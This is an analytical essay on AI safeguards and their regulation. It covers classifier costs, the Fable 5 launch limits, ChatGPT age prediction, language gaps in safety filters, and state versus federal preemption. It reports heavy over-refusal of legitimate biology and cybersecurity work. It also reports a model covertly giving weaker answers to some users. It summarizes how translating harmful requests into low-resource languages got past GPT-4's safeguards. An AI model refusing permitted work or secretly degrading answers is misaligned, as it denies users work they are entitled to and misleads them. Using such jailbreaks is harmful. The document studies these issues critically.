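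*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage system that needs much less compute. The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation that checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which examines the request and the answer together. Because a suspicious probe result leads only to a second check, the probe can be oversensitive without blocking many users.

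The researchers ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 and describes the change in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, as an 87% drop. Those two refusal rates come from different measurements, however. Cunningham and colleagues also compared the old and new designs more directly:

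| Measure | Older system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost, with the older system set at 100 | 100 | 3.5 |
| Share of real requests refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempted attacks | 0.019 | 0.005 |

In this comparison, refusals fell by about a third and the computation required fell by more than 96%. Two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one, but they required more computation and testers found serious weaknesses in them more often.

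The fall in cost strengthens the case for extension, because a company can no longer easily blame computing costs for leaving a product unguarded. It helps less with cheap models, because the separate classifier costs about the same whichever model it guards. A system that adds 1% to the cost of an expensive model could add about 10% to the cost of one that costs a tenth as much. In earlier work, Anthropic found that using one of its small models to filter requests to a larger one added about 25% to the larger model's running costs.

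Even when a classifier is cheaper to run, a company also has to decide how many topics it should cover. The 0.05% rate is for a narrow set of weapons questions, and a company that uses the same technology to block most of biology will block many more harmless requests.

### Engineering and privacy in each channel

A probe reads the internal activity of one model, so a company has to train a separate probe for each model it guards. It also has to decide what happens in each product when a classifier blocks a request. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request to Claude Fable 5 went automatically to the weaker Opus 4.8. Through the developer interface, a blocked request returned a refusal unless the developer had switched on this fallback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

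In a test of graduate-level science questions by the evaluation company Vals AI, the combined system answered about 93% correctly with the fallback on. When the testers counted refusals as failures, the score fell to about 56%. A company that extends a classifier to its developer interface without the fallback therefore gives programmers a much worse product than app users get.

Building safeguards also takes staff. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. The staff who moved had to put other work aside.

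Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. The 30-day storage rule that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 covered all traffic to its most capable models, including traffic through other companies' platforms. The company promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looked at it. The stored data helps the company detect misuse and correct false positives, so users also benefit from it.

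Some customers would not accept data retention. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable because Anthropic would have stored the secret questions. Anthropic responded with its system of customer-held records, which it developed with more than 100 customers. Until that system is ready, the company lets eligible customers use Fable with no data retention. This interim rule is laxer than the one it replaces, and it is defensible only if the company knows enough about those customers to do without the records.

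### Fable 5's launch restrictions

Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic said that the classifiers together intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the burden was very uneven. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, so a biologist could hardly use the model for work, even though a novelist might never have noticed the safeguards.

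Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the settings "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The restrictions may also have cost Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

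The angriest complaints were about a restriction that users could not see. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed it in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document. When Fable detected a request about advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, it deliberately gave a weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and said it would avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms.

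Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the practice "appalling" and said it made Anthropic look hostile to science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase its power over them. Showing users a notice would not resolve his objection, because Anthropic could still use the model in ways they could not.

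Anthropic apologized the day after the launch, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the limits visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The episode shows why the number of false positives can be a poor measure of the harm they do. Someone who sees a refusal can ask another model, but someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend days building on it. Hidden limits also give every user a reason to suspect that ordinary mistakes are deliberate, even though the safeguard never affects the vast majority of users. Secrecy may make a safeguard harder to evade, but here it also reduced trust in all of the model's answers.

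Before it retrained the biology classifier in August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and consulted experts inside and outside the company. The 85% fall in diverted requests mainly helped students, people who wanted to understand symptoms or laboratory results, and doctors and nurses with clinical questions. Drug developers and other professional researchers gained much less and had to wait for vetted access.

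Anthropic said that perfecting the classifier first would have delayed Fable's general release by weeks or months. Launching with a broad safeguard gave other users the model sooner but disadvantaged biologists. The company said the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement didn't include a catch rate, so outsiders can't tell how much protection, if any, the company gave up.

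The classifier added after the suspension had made false positives more common in coding. Anthropic changed its cybersecurity safeguards in September with Fable 5.1 and told programmers to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that drop came from letting the model look for software vulnerabilities, which the company had previously blocked on purpose. Anthropic presented the change as a reduction in false positives, but this part of it withdrew a safeguard.

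### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI faces a different problem with teenagers, because it often doesn't know which users need the stricter safeguard. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and the owner's stated age. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), users whose age remains uncertain get the version for under-18s, which limits graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. Adults given this version by mistake can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

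The system misclassifies both adults and minors. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* cites a March report in The Wall Street Journal that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* puts the number of underage users at 100 million a week. If the error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million would get the adult version. The real number is probably lower, because some teenagers give their true age when they sign up.

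The burden on adults depends on how often the system mistakes them for minors. Suppose that ChatGPT has 900 million adult users as well as those 100 million minors, and that the system misclassifies 5% of the adults. The stricter version would then cover 88 million minors and 45 million adults, or about one adult for every two minors. This ratio is far better than 5,300 to one because minors are common among ChatGPT's users, while people seeking mass-casualty weapons are extremely rare. A strict default for uncertain cases is therefore easier to justify here, especially since misclassified adults can still use most of the product.

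The same 12% error rate was a strong argument against loosening the rules for adults. OpenAI had planned an "adult mode" that could produce erotic content, and millions of minors misclassified as adults could have used it. The company's mental health advisers unanimously opposed the plan. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved it indefinitely in March after employees and investors also objected.

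Some adults resent having to prove their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users who disliked having to give more personal details to correct the chatbot's mistake. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* points out that the system gathers ever more behavioural data, and that users appeal through a biometric check, which OpenAI doesn't plainly describe as biometric.

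In August, OpenAI turned the under-18 settings into a separate product with study tools and more alerts for parents (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Under OpenAI's current rules, a new age estimate can move someone into the teen version even after they have used the adult one (*Age prediction in ChatGPT*). To verify someone's age, Persona may ask for a selfie, an identity document or both, which it deletes within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. It stops predicting a person's age once Persona has verified it, so an adult can avoid the privacy loss of age prediction by accepting the privacy loss of verification.

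Tests in autumn 2026 suggest that many teenagers still don't get the teen version of ChatGPT. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. The testers wrote about puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually said repeatedly that they were 13. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports for the institute that none of the accounts moved to the teen version. A week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns of use, but there is little reason to wait for a pattern once a user has stated their age.

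Teenagers who reached the teen version were not always better protected either. It refused sexual role play and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult than before. But among replies to prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis service, the share naming a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% afterwards. Testers on new accounts discussed self-harm for up to an hour without triggering an alert to a parent. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on newly linked accounts, though the institute also saw alerts fail well after that.

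Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who worries that parents will not realize how little has changed. A safeguard that doesn't work can do harm if it leads parents to supervise less, and extending it to more accounts would give more parents false confidence.

Fowler wants OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until the company can show that the protections work, and to identify teenagers faster or check ages more strictly. Stricter checks would help only if they covered most users, so many more adults would have to show their face or an identity document. OpenAI could avoid age checks by giving everyone the teen version, but adults would lose violent fiction and other material that is legal for them. No option reliably protects teenagers while preserving both adults' privacy and their access.

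### Safeguards that fail in some languages

Gaps between languages are much harder to defend. Developers have far more training data in English than in Zulu, so a safeguard may work well in one and badly in the other even though no one chose the difference. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach used a translation program to put harmful English requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. For 79% of the requests, at least one of the four translations got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, compared with less than 1% for the English originals. GPT-4 is long out of date, but these figures show how large such a gap can be.

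The usual reasons for a difference in safeguards don't apply here, because the model and the product are the same and a user's language doesn't show whether they are a vetted professional. Withdrawing the English safeguard would expose the people it now protects without protecting Zulu speakers any better. This levelling down would be especially pointless if the safeguard offers help to people in a mental health crisis.

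The gap also weakens the company's existing protection. Suppose 1% of the 100 million daily requests are in Zulu, and the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests in English but only 50% in Zulu. Anyone can use a translation program. If all 100 people with harmful requests switch to Zulu, the classifier stops 50 of them instead of 95. Raising the Zulu catch rate to 95% would stop the other 45. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, the improved classifier would block at most 5,000 harmless Zulu requests a day, or about 110 for each additional harmful one stopped.

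That is the most favourable case. If nobody switches languages, only about one harmful request a day is in Zulu, and the ratio could be as high as 11,000 to one. The company can't predict how many attackers will switch, but an unguarded language becomes more attractive to them as the English safeguard improves.

Extending the safeguard requires fluent speakers to write and check examples, and the company has to measure errors separately in each language. If the improved classifier wrongly blocked 5% of harmless Zulu requests, the company's overall false positive rate would rise only from 0.5% to about 0.55%. Hardly anyone looking at the overall rate would notice, although harmless requests in Zulu would be blocked ten times as often as those in other languages. The company would find the problem if it set minimum rates in each language for stopping dangerous requests and answering harmless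 ones.

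## Floors, ceilings and single standards across jurisdictions

A company that applies the same safeguards to all its products and languages can still face different rules in different places. A central authority, such as the European Union or the US Congress, can address these differences. It can set a floor (a minimum that lower authorities may exceed), a ceiling (a limit on how strict their rules may be), or a single standard that is both. It can also leave the rules as they are but require each place to accept products that comply with another's rules.

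### Who may still be stricter

EU lawyers call a floor "minimum harmonisation". The 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, for example, lets any member state give consumers more protection than the directive does. Americans call it "floor preemption"; "preemption" means that federal law displaces state law. The federal minimum wage, for example, is $7.25 an hour, and about 30 states require more. A floor raises standards in the laxest places and leaves the strictest unchanged, although companies in a strict place may press its government to lower its standard to the floor.

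Under maximum harmonisation, the common rule is a ceiling as well as a floor. Belgium used to ban most offers that tied a free extra to a purchase. A competitor invoked the ban against the oil company Total, which was giving drivers free breakdown cover with their fuel. The Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that Belgium could not keep such a broad ban, because an EU directive had fully harmonised the rules on unfair commercial practices.

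US federal law sets a similar ceiling for slaughterhouses by forbidding states to add to the federal rules. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court therefore blocked California's ban on slaughtering pigs that could not walk. A single standard can raise or lower protection, depending on where the central authority sets it, and afterwards only that authority can change it.

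Mutual recognition lets each place keep strict rules for its own producers but not apply them to imports that are lawful where they come from. The Court of Justice established the principle in 1979, after Germany barred cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, for containing too little alcohol. Germany argued that weak drinks might make people more tolerant of alcohol, but the court rejected the argument. A government can still refuse an import for a strong enough reason, such as public health. When it can't, its own producers face stricter rules than their foreign rivals and have a reason to demand looser ones. Standards therefore tend to fall, though not always, because some customers prefer the stricter product. German brewers, for example, still advertise their old purity law, which Germany can no longer impose on foreign beer.

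Suppose states A, B and C require a chatbot's safeguards to stop 60%, 80% and 95% of dangerous test requests, respectively, and a central authority chooses 80% as the common figure. Assume also that, under mutual recognition, every company gets approved in state A.

| Method | Who may be stricter | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No common rule | Any state | 60% | 80% | 95% |
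| Floor | Any state | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Ceiling without a floor | No state, above 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Single standard | No state | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mutual recognition | Any state, but only for its own companies | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If an attacker can use a service in any of the three states, the lowest figure matters most. A floor and a single standard both raise it from 60% to 80%. State C keeps its 95% only under the floor. The floor also lets any state raise its own standard if 80% turns out to be too low, whereas under a single standard every state has to wait for the central authority to act.

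The EU's AI Act mostly sets a single standard. Member states can't add restrictions on AI systems in the areas it covers unless the Act allows them to. For example, they can pass laws that protect workers from their employers' use of AI, and they can set tighter limits on remote face recognition.

### New York's RAISE Act before and after its rewrite

The United States has no federal safety statute for the most advanced AI models, so states have written their own. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first, SB 53, in September 2025 and presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it.

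Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail. City & State New York (2025) reported that she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53 and that legislators won a handful of stricter terms. She signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments repealed and replaced the original article, according to the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

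The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the bill as the legislature first passed it. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) compare the rewritten version with California's law. Both states now define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

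| Duty | New York as passed | California | New York as amended | Change in New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | $500 million or more in yearly revenue | Mixed |
| Harm covered | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50, or $1 billion | More than 50, or $1 billion | Stricter |
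| Safety plan | Publish and implement | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Little change |
| Safeguards | Must prevent unreasonable risk | Company describes its own | Company describes its own | Weaker |
| Release | Banned if it creates unreasonable risk | No ban | No ban | Weaker |
| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Summaries only | Summaries only | Weaker |
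| Report on each new model | None | Required | Required | Stricter |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours, for fewer kinds of incident | Weaker, but faster than California |
| Risks from internal use | No regular report | Summary every three months | Summary every three months | Stricter |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Yes | None | None; weaker than California |
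| Registration and fees | None | None | Required of large developers | Stricter than both |
| Regulator's power to write rules | None | Very limited | Broad | Stricter than both |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Weaker, but above California for repeat violations |

The amendments removed New York's only direct rules on safeguards. Companies now have to publish a safety plan and follow it, as in California, but they decide how strong its safeguards are. A company can also loosen its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Neither law forbids a competitor clause like OpenAI's.

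New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but narrowed which incidents developers must report. The original bill would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet. Under the amended act, the developer has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury.

Coverage widened in some ways and narrowed in others. A start-up that has spent $200 million on training but earns little no longer has to publish a safety plan, although it must report on each new frontier model. The original bill also covered some smaller models trained on the answers of larger ones, and the new definition leaves out those below 10²⁶ operations. In findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislature noted that models from smaller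 companies might become dangerous and that it might then need to pass further laws.

New York's original bill was stricter than California's law in only some respects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), written before the rewrite, found California's requirements more detailed, though its penalties were lower. New York's cut in penalties brought it closer to California, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* points out. Companies that operate in both states can now use one set of definitions and one safety plan. The rewrite gave the public in New York more information about AI models but removed a rule that could have kept a dangerous model off the market.

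Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires audits by outsiders, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A state that copies other states' laws can still add a duty, and others may copy that too, unless Congress stops them.

### Attempts to override state laws

In 2025, a budget bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have imposed a ceiling on state regulation without setting a federal standard. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The White House then tried to discourage state laws through an executive order, issued on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money.

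Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which federal law would displace conflicting state AI laws. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

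Pressure may weaken or block state laws even without that power. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May with a weaker one based on giving people notice, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. A Utah bill by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia would have required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

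Proposals in Congress changed a great deal during 2026:

| Proposal | Federal duties | What states could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | No AI safety standard | Very little about AI for ten years |
| Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | A safety framework with independent verification | Regulate the use of AI, but not the development of models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Safety plans, audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Regulate the use of AI, but add no new duties for developers in three areas |
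| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | The same, with wider incident reporting and new audits | Be stricter than the federal law |

The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper notes that the draft defined "development" as whatever a developer does before deployment, which would include most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans among the more than 200 state legislators who asked Congress to remove the preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI safety, but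 concluded that its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with four other members, would preempt state law only on the subjects that the bill itself regulates. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The word "new" leaves room for dispute over existing laws, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets.

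The bill would also have been stricter than those state laws. Large developers would need an independent audit every year. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have a licensed outside body continually assessing whether their safeguards were adequate. The Commerce Secretary could suspend, initially for 45 days, a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day for most duties, and $10 million for disobeying one of the Secretary's emergency orders. The bill would have raised protection in all 50 states on the day it took effect, but as a single standard it would have prevented any of them from going further.

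Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and on 19 November Trahan released a revised summary that replaces the ceiling with a floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her revision would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. She has not published the full text.

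As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law overriding the state frontier AI statutes, and New York's is due to take effect within weeks. A federal floor looks more likely than it did in the summer but is far from certain. Donald Trump is still president, and Democrats will have too few seats in either chamber to override a veto without Republican votes.

A floor also requires someone to decide which laws are stricter, which can be hard. New York sets a shorter deadline for incident reports than California, 72 hours rather than 15 days, but only California protects whistleblowers. Neither law is clearly more protective overall, so a court or agency would have to compare them duty by duty. Some differences don't make a law stricter. For example, if a state form required the same facts in a different order, Congress could override it without weakening anyone's protection.

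### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409 takes another approach and relies on companies to volunteer. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a framework under which a developer can do three things:

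- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose which partners get early access.

The order expressly bars using this section to require licences or approval before release. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. The order contains no clause overriding state law, so it sets neither a floor nor a ceiling.

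Voluntary access can still make treatment more equal if every leading developer takes part, since officials would then test their models in the same way. But the companies most willing to cooperate are probably not the ones with the weakest safeguards. Developers could also reasonably wonder how voluntary the arrangement was, because ten days later the government used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5.

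### One national rule or state freedom

The industry's main argument is that companies can't easily follow 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave examples at a debate on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some online safety laws require a service to check users' ages while limiting the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. States may also define the same AI product differently. Schruers said the costs fall hardest on small businesses, and that some services might leave a state rather than comply.

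The chief economist of CCIA, a tech trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from businesses adopting AI faster. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also concerns state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Those two laws cover only the few companies that train the largest models, and they put their heaviest duties on those with at least about $500 million in revenue. Small businesses that only use such a model have no duties under either law.

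A better argument for a national rule is that catastrophic harm crosses state lines. If someone uses a chatbot in a state without safety rules to plan an attack, the victims may live in California. Fiefia accepts that the federal government should deal with such risks, but wants states to keep control of issues such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) also presents a national framework as the goal. The danger from lax states is a reason for a floor, but supporters of a ceiling also have to show that stricter states do harm, for example by making defensive tools unavailable or making companies spend money on paperwork that they could have spent on safety.

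State freedom is most valuable when nobody knows which rules work. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and the spread of audits from Illinois's law to the federal bill would fit that description, though Congress may have had the idea independently. He also objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A three-year freeze imposed in June 2023 would have lasted until June 2026, by which time Claude Fable 5 was on the market. States can respond to such a change while Congress is still debating it.

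Butler proposes that Congress find the strongest protections in state law and match them nationally. A federal law that strict would leave states little reason to go further, and if a company couldn't obey both state and federal law, courts could apply the ordinary rule that federal law prevails. Companies would get most of the uniformity they want, but under a stricter standard than most of them have in mind.

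### When companies apply the strictest rule everywhere

Companies sometimes even out rules without any order from a central authority. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state's standards for car exhaust. Federal law has long let California set stricter standards than the national ones, with federal permission, and lets other states adopt them. Carmakers did not want to lose so large a market, and both other states and Congress later moved towards California's rules. (Congress cancelled three of California's permissions in 2025.)

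In Vogel's explanation, a large, rich jurisdiction adopts strict rules, and foreign producers must comply to sell there. Producers who already comply then have a reason to support the same rules elsewhere, because their rivals would bear the cost too. Trade agreements and shared institutions make this more likely by giving the strict jurisdiction influence over its partners. Compliance also has to be cheap compared with losing the market. Vogel thought this was true of many environmental and consumer rules, and less true of labour standards.

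Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described a similar Brussels effect in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. She gives five conditions under which EU rules spread through companies' own decisions:

- **Market size:** companies can't afford to give up EU customers.
- **Regulatory capacity:** the EU has the expertise and the penalties to enforce its rules.
- **Strict standards:** the EU chooses to regulate more strictly than others do.
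- **Inelastic targets:** the rule applies to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Investors, by contrast, can move their capital to another country.
- **Non-divisibility:** making separate versions for different markets is illegal, technically difficult or too expensive.

Bradford distinguishes this de facto effect from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the EU's law. New York's rewrite was an unusual de jure effect of California's law. Copying California weakened several of the duties New York had planned, so the rewrite raised standards only compared with having no law.

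Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), while the AI Act was still a proposal. They expected both de facto and de jure effects for parts of the Act, and thought the de facto effect especially likely among large US technology companies whose systems the Act would class as high-risk. They thought much depended on how early in development a company would have to create a separate version for Europe. A separate version is expensive if a rule affects the training data or the underlying model, because the company has to duplicate that work, but it costs very little if the rule affects only a notice on the screen.

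The company's decision can be written as a comparison. Let *S* be the yearly cost of keeping a separate version for the strict market, and *L* the yearly profit that the company would lose elsewhere if it followed the strict rule everywhere. It applies the rule worldwide if:

*S* > *L*

Suppose following a strict rule in its other markets would cost an AI company $40 million a year. If the rule concerns training, and a second model costs $500 million a year to train and maintain, the company follows the rule everywhere. If the rule concerns only what the model may answer, and a filter for one region costs $1 million, the company limits the change to that region. If even the cheapest way to comply costs more than the company earns in the strict market, it may leave that market. Customers there then lose the product, and no one elsewhere gains protection.

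### One framework for California and the EU

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as both the safety plan that SB 53 requires and the public summary required under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Both laws require the company to explain how it assesses severe risks, protects its models' weights and responds to incidents, so two separate documents would repeat much of the same material.

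Where the two laws differ, OpenAI often uses the wider scope. Its framework covers models that either law regulates. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so the framework can apply to models that are below the threshold in SB 53. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which the EU code includes but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not. OpenAI describes its work on that risk as exploratory.

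This is some evidence of movement toward the stricter standard, at least in what OpenAI publishes. A reader in California learns about risks that California's law doesn't require the company to discuss. But the framework mainly describes procedures, and publishing the same description everywhere takes almost no extra work. Under the framework, OpenAI fits its safeguards to each model and how it is deployed, so users in two countries could still get different safeguards.

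It is also unclear whether the laws changed much of what OpenAI does. The company designed the document to meet "baseline legal requirements" and keeps its own Preparedness Framework for practices that its announcement of the new document described as going beyond them. If OpenAI already followed most of these procedures, the laws made it explain them and let regulators punish it for failing to do what it said. That is useful, but a smaller effect than the one Bradford's theory describes.

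### What Grok blocked everywhere and what it blocked in some places

The restrictions on Grok's images of real people in January 2026 affected what users could do, which makes them a better test. On 14 January, X announced three measures for the Grok account on its network:

| Measure | Where it applied | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| No editing of pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, such as bikinis | Worldwide | All users, including subscribers |
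| Creating and editing images only with a paid subscription | Worldwide | All users |
| No generating of new images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | Only where such images are illegal | All users in those places |

The third measure also applied to the version of Grok built into X. The company did not name the places where it considered the images illegal.

The first measure partly supports Vogel and Bradford. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom was investigating X. California's attorney general announced an investigation the same day. Under pressure in several jurisdictions, the company ended the practice that had caused the most anger, even for users whose governments had not objected. It may have been responding to bad publicity as much as to law. The measure applied worldwide but not in every product. Kurtenbach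 found the next morning that free users could still edit images through Grok's own website and app.

With the third measure, the company obeyed strict governments within their borders and kept the feature elsewhere, which the theories suggest it should rarely do. Generating a new image and editing a photograph can do similar harm to the person shown, so the danger alone doesn't explain why one restriction was global and the other regional. The company gave no detailed reason for the difference, but a regional block let it keep whatever subscriptions the feature was attracting in other countries.

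### Why software makes regional limits cheap

A carmaker that wants to sell a dirtier engine outside California has to design it, test it and keep the two kinds of car apart in its factories. An AI company can run the same model for everyone and switch a filter on or off depending on the user's country. The user's internet address usually reveals the country, and a billing address or app store account can help confirm it. *S* in the earlier comparison is therefore close to zero, so even a small loss of business from applying the strict rule elsewhere is enough for the company to apply it only where it is required.

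Bradford's fifth condition therefore often fails for rules about what a chatbot may answer. It is more likely to hold for rules about the model or the company as a whole. A developer can't protect a model's weights from theft only in France, and if it has to test a model for dangerous abilities before a European release, it has the results for every other market too. Rules on training are also hard to confine to one region, because training a second leading model is expensive. Developers are likely to extend the stricter standard to other markets for security, testing and published safety plans, but much less likely to do so for refusals and image filters, the safeguards users notice most.

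A regional limit also protects less than a regional rule for cars does. A user in a strict country can use a virtual private network to route the connection through another country and appear to be there. Open-weight models are even harder to confine. Meta's 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use them, but Meta can't easily tell who is running a downloaded copy.

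A government can make it harder for a company to limit a safeguard to one region by basing the rule on something the company can't easily detect. The US export directive of June 2026 depended on users' nationality, which is harder to identify than their country, so Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone. Similarly, Ireland could prohibit Grok from making undressed images of people who live in Ireland, wherever the user is. Grok can't tell from a photograph where someone lives, so the simplest way to comply would be to stop making such images of any real person. Ireland might struggle to enforce this rule against a company abroad, but the rule would protect its residents from users in other countries, which a block on Irish users would not.
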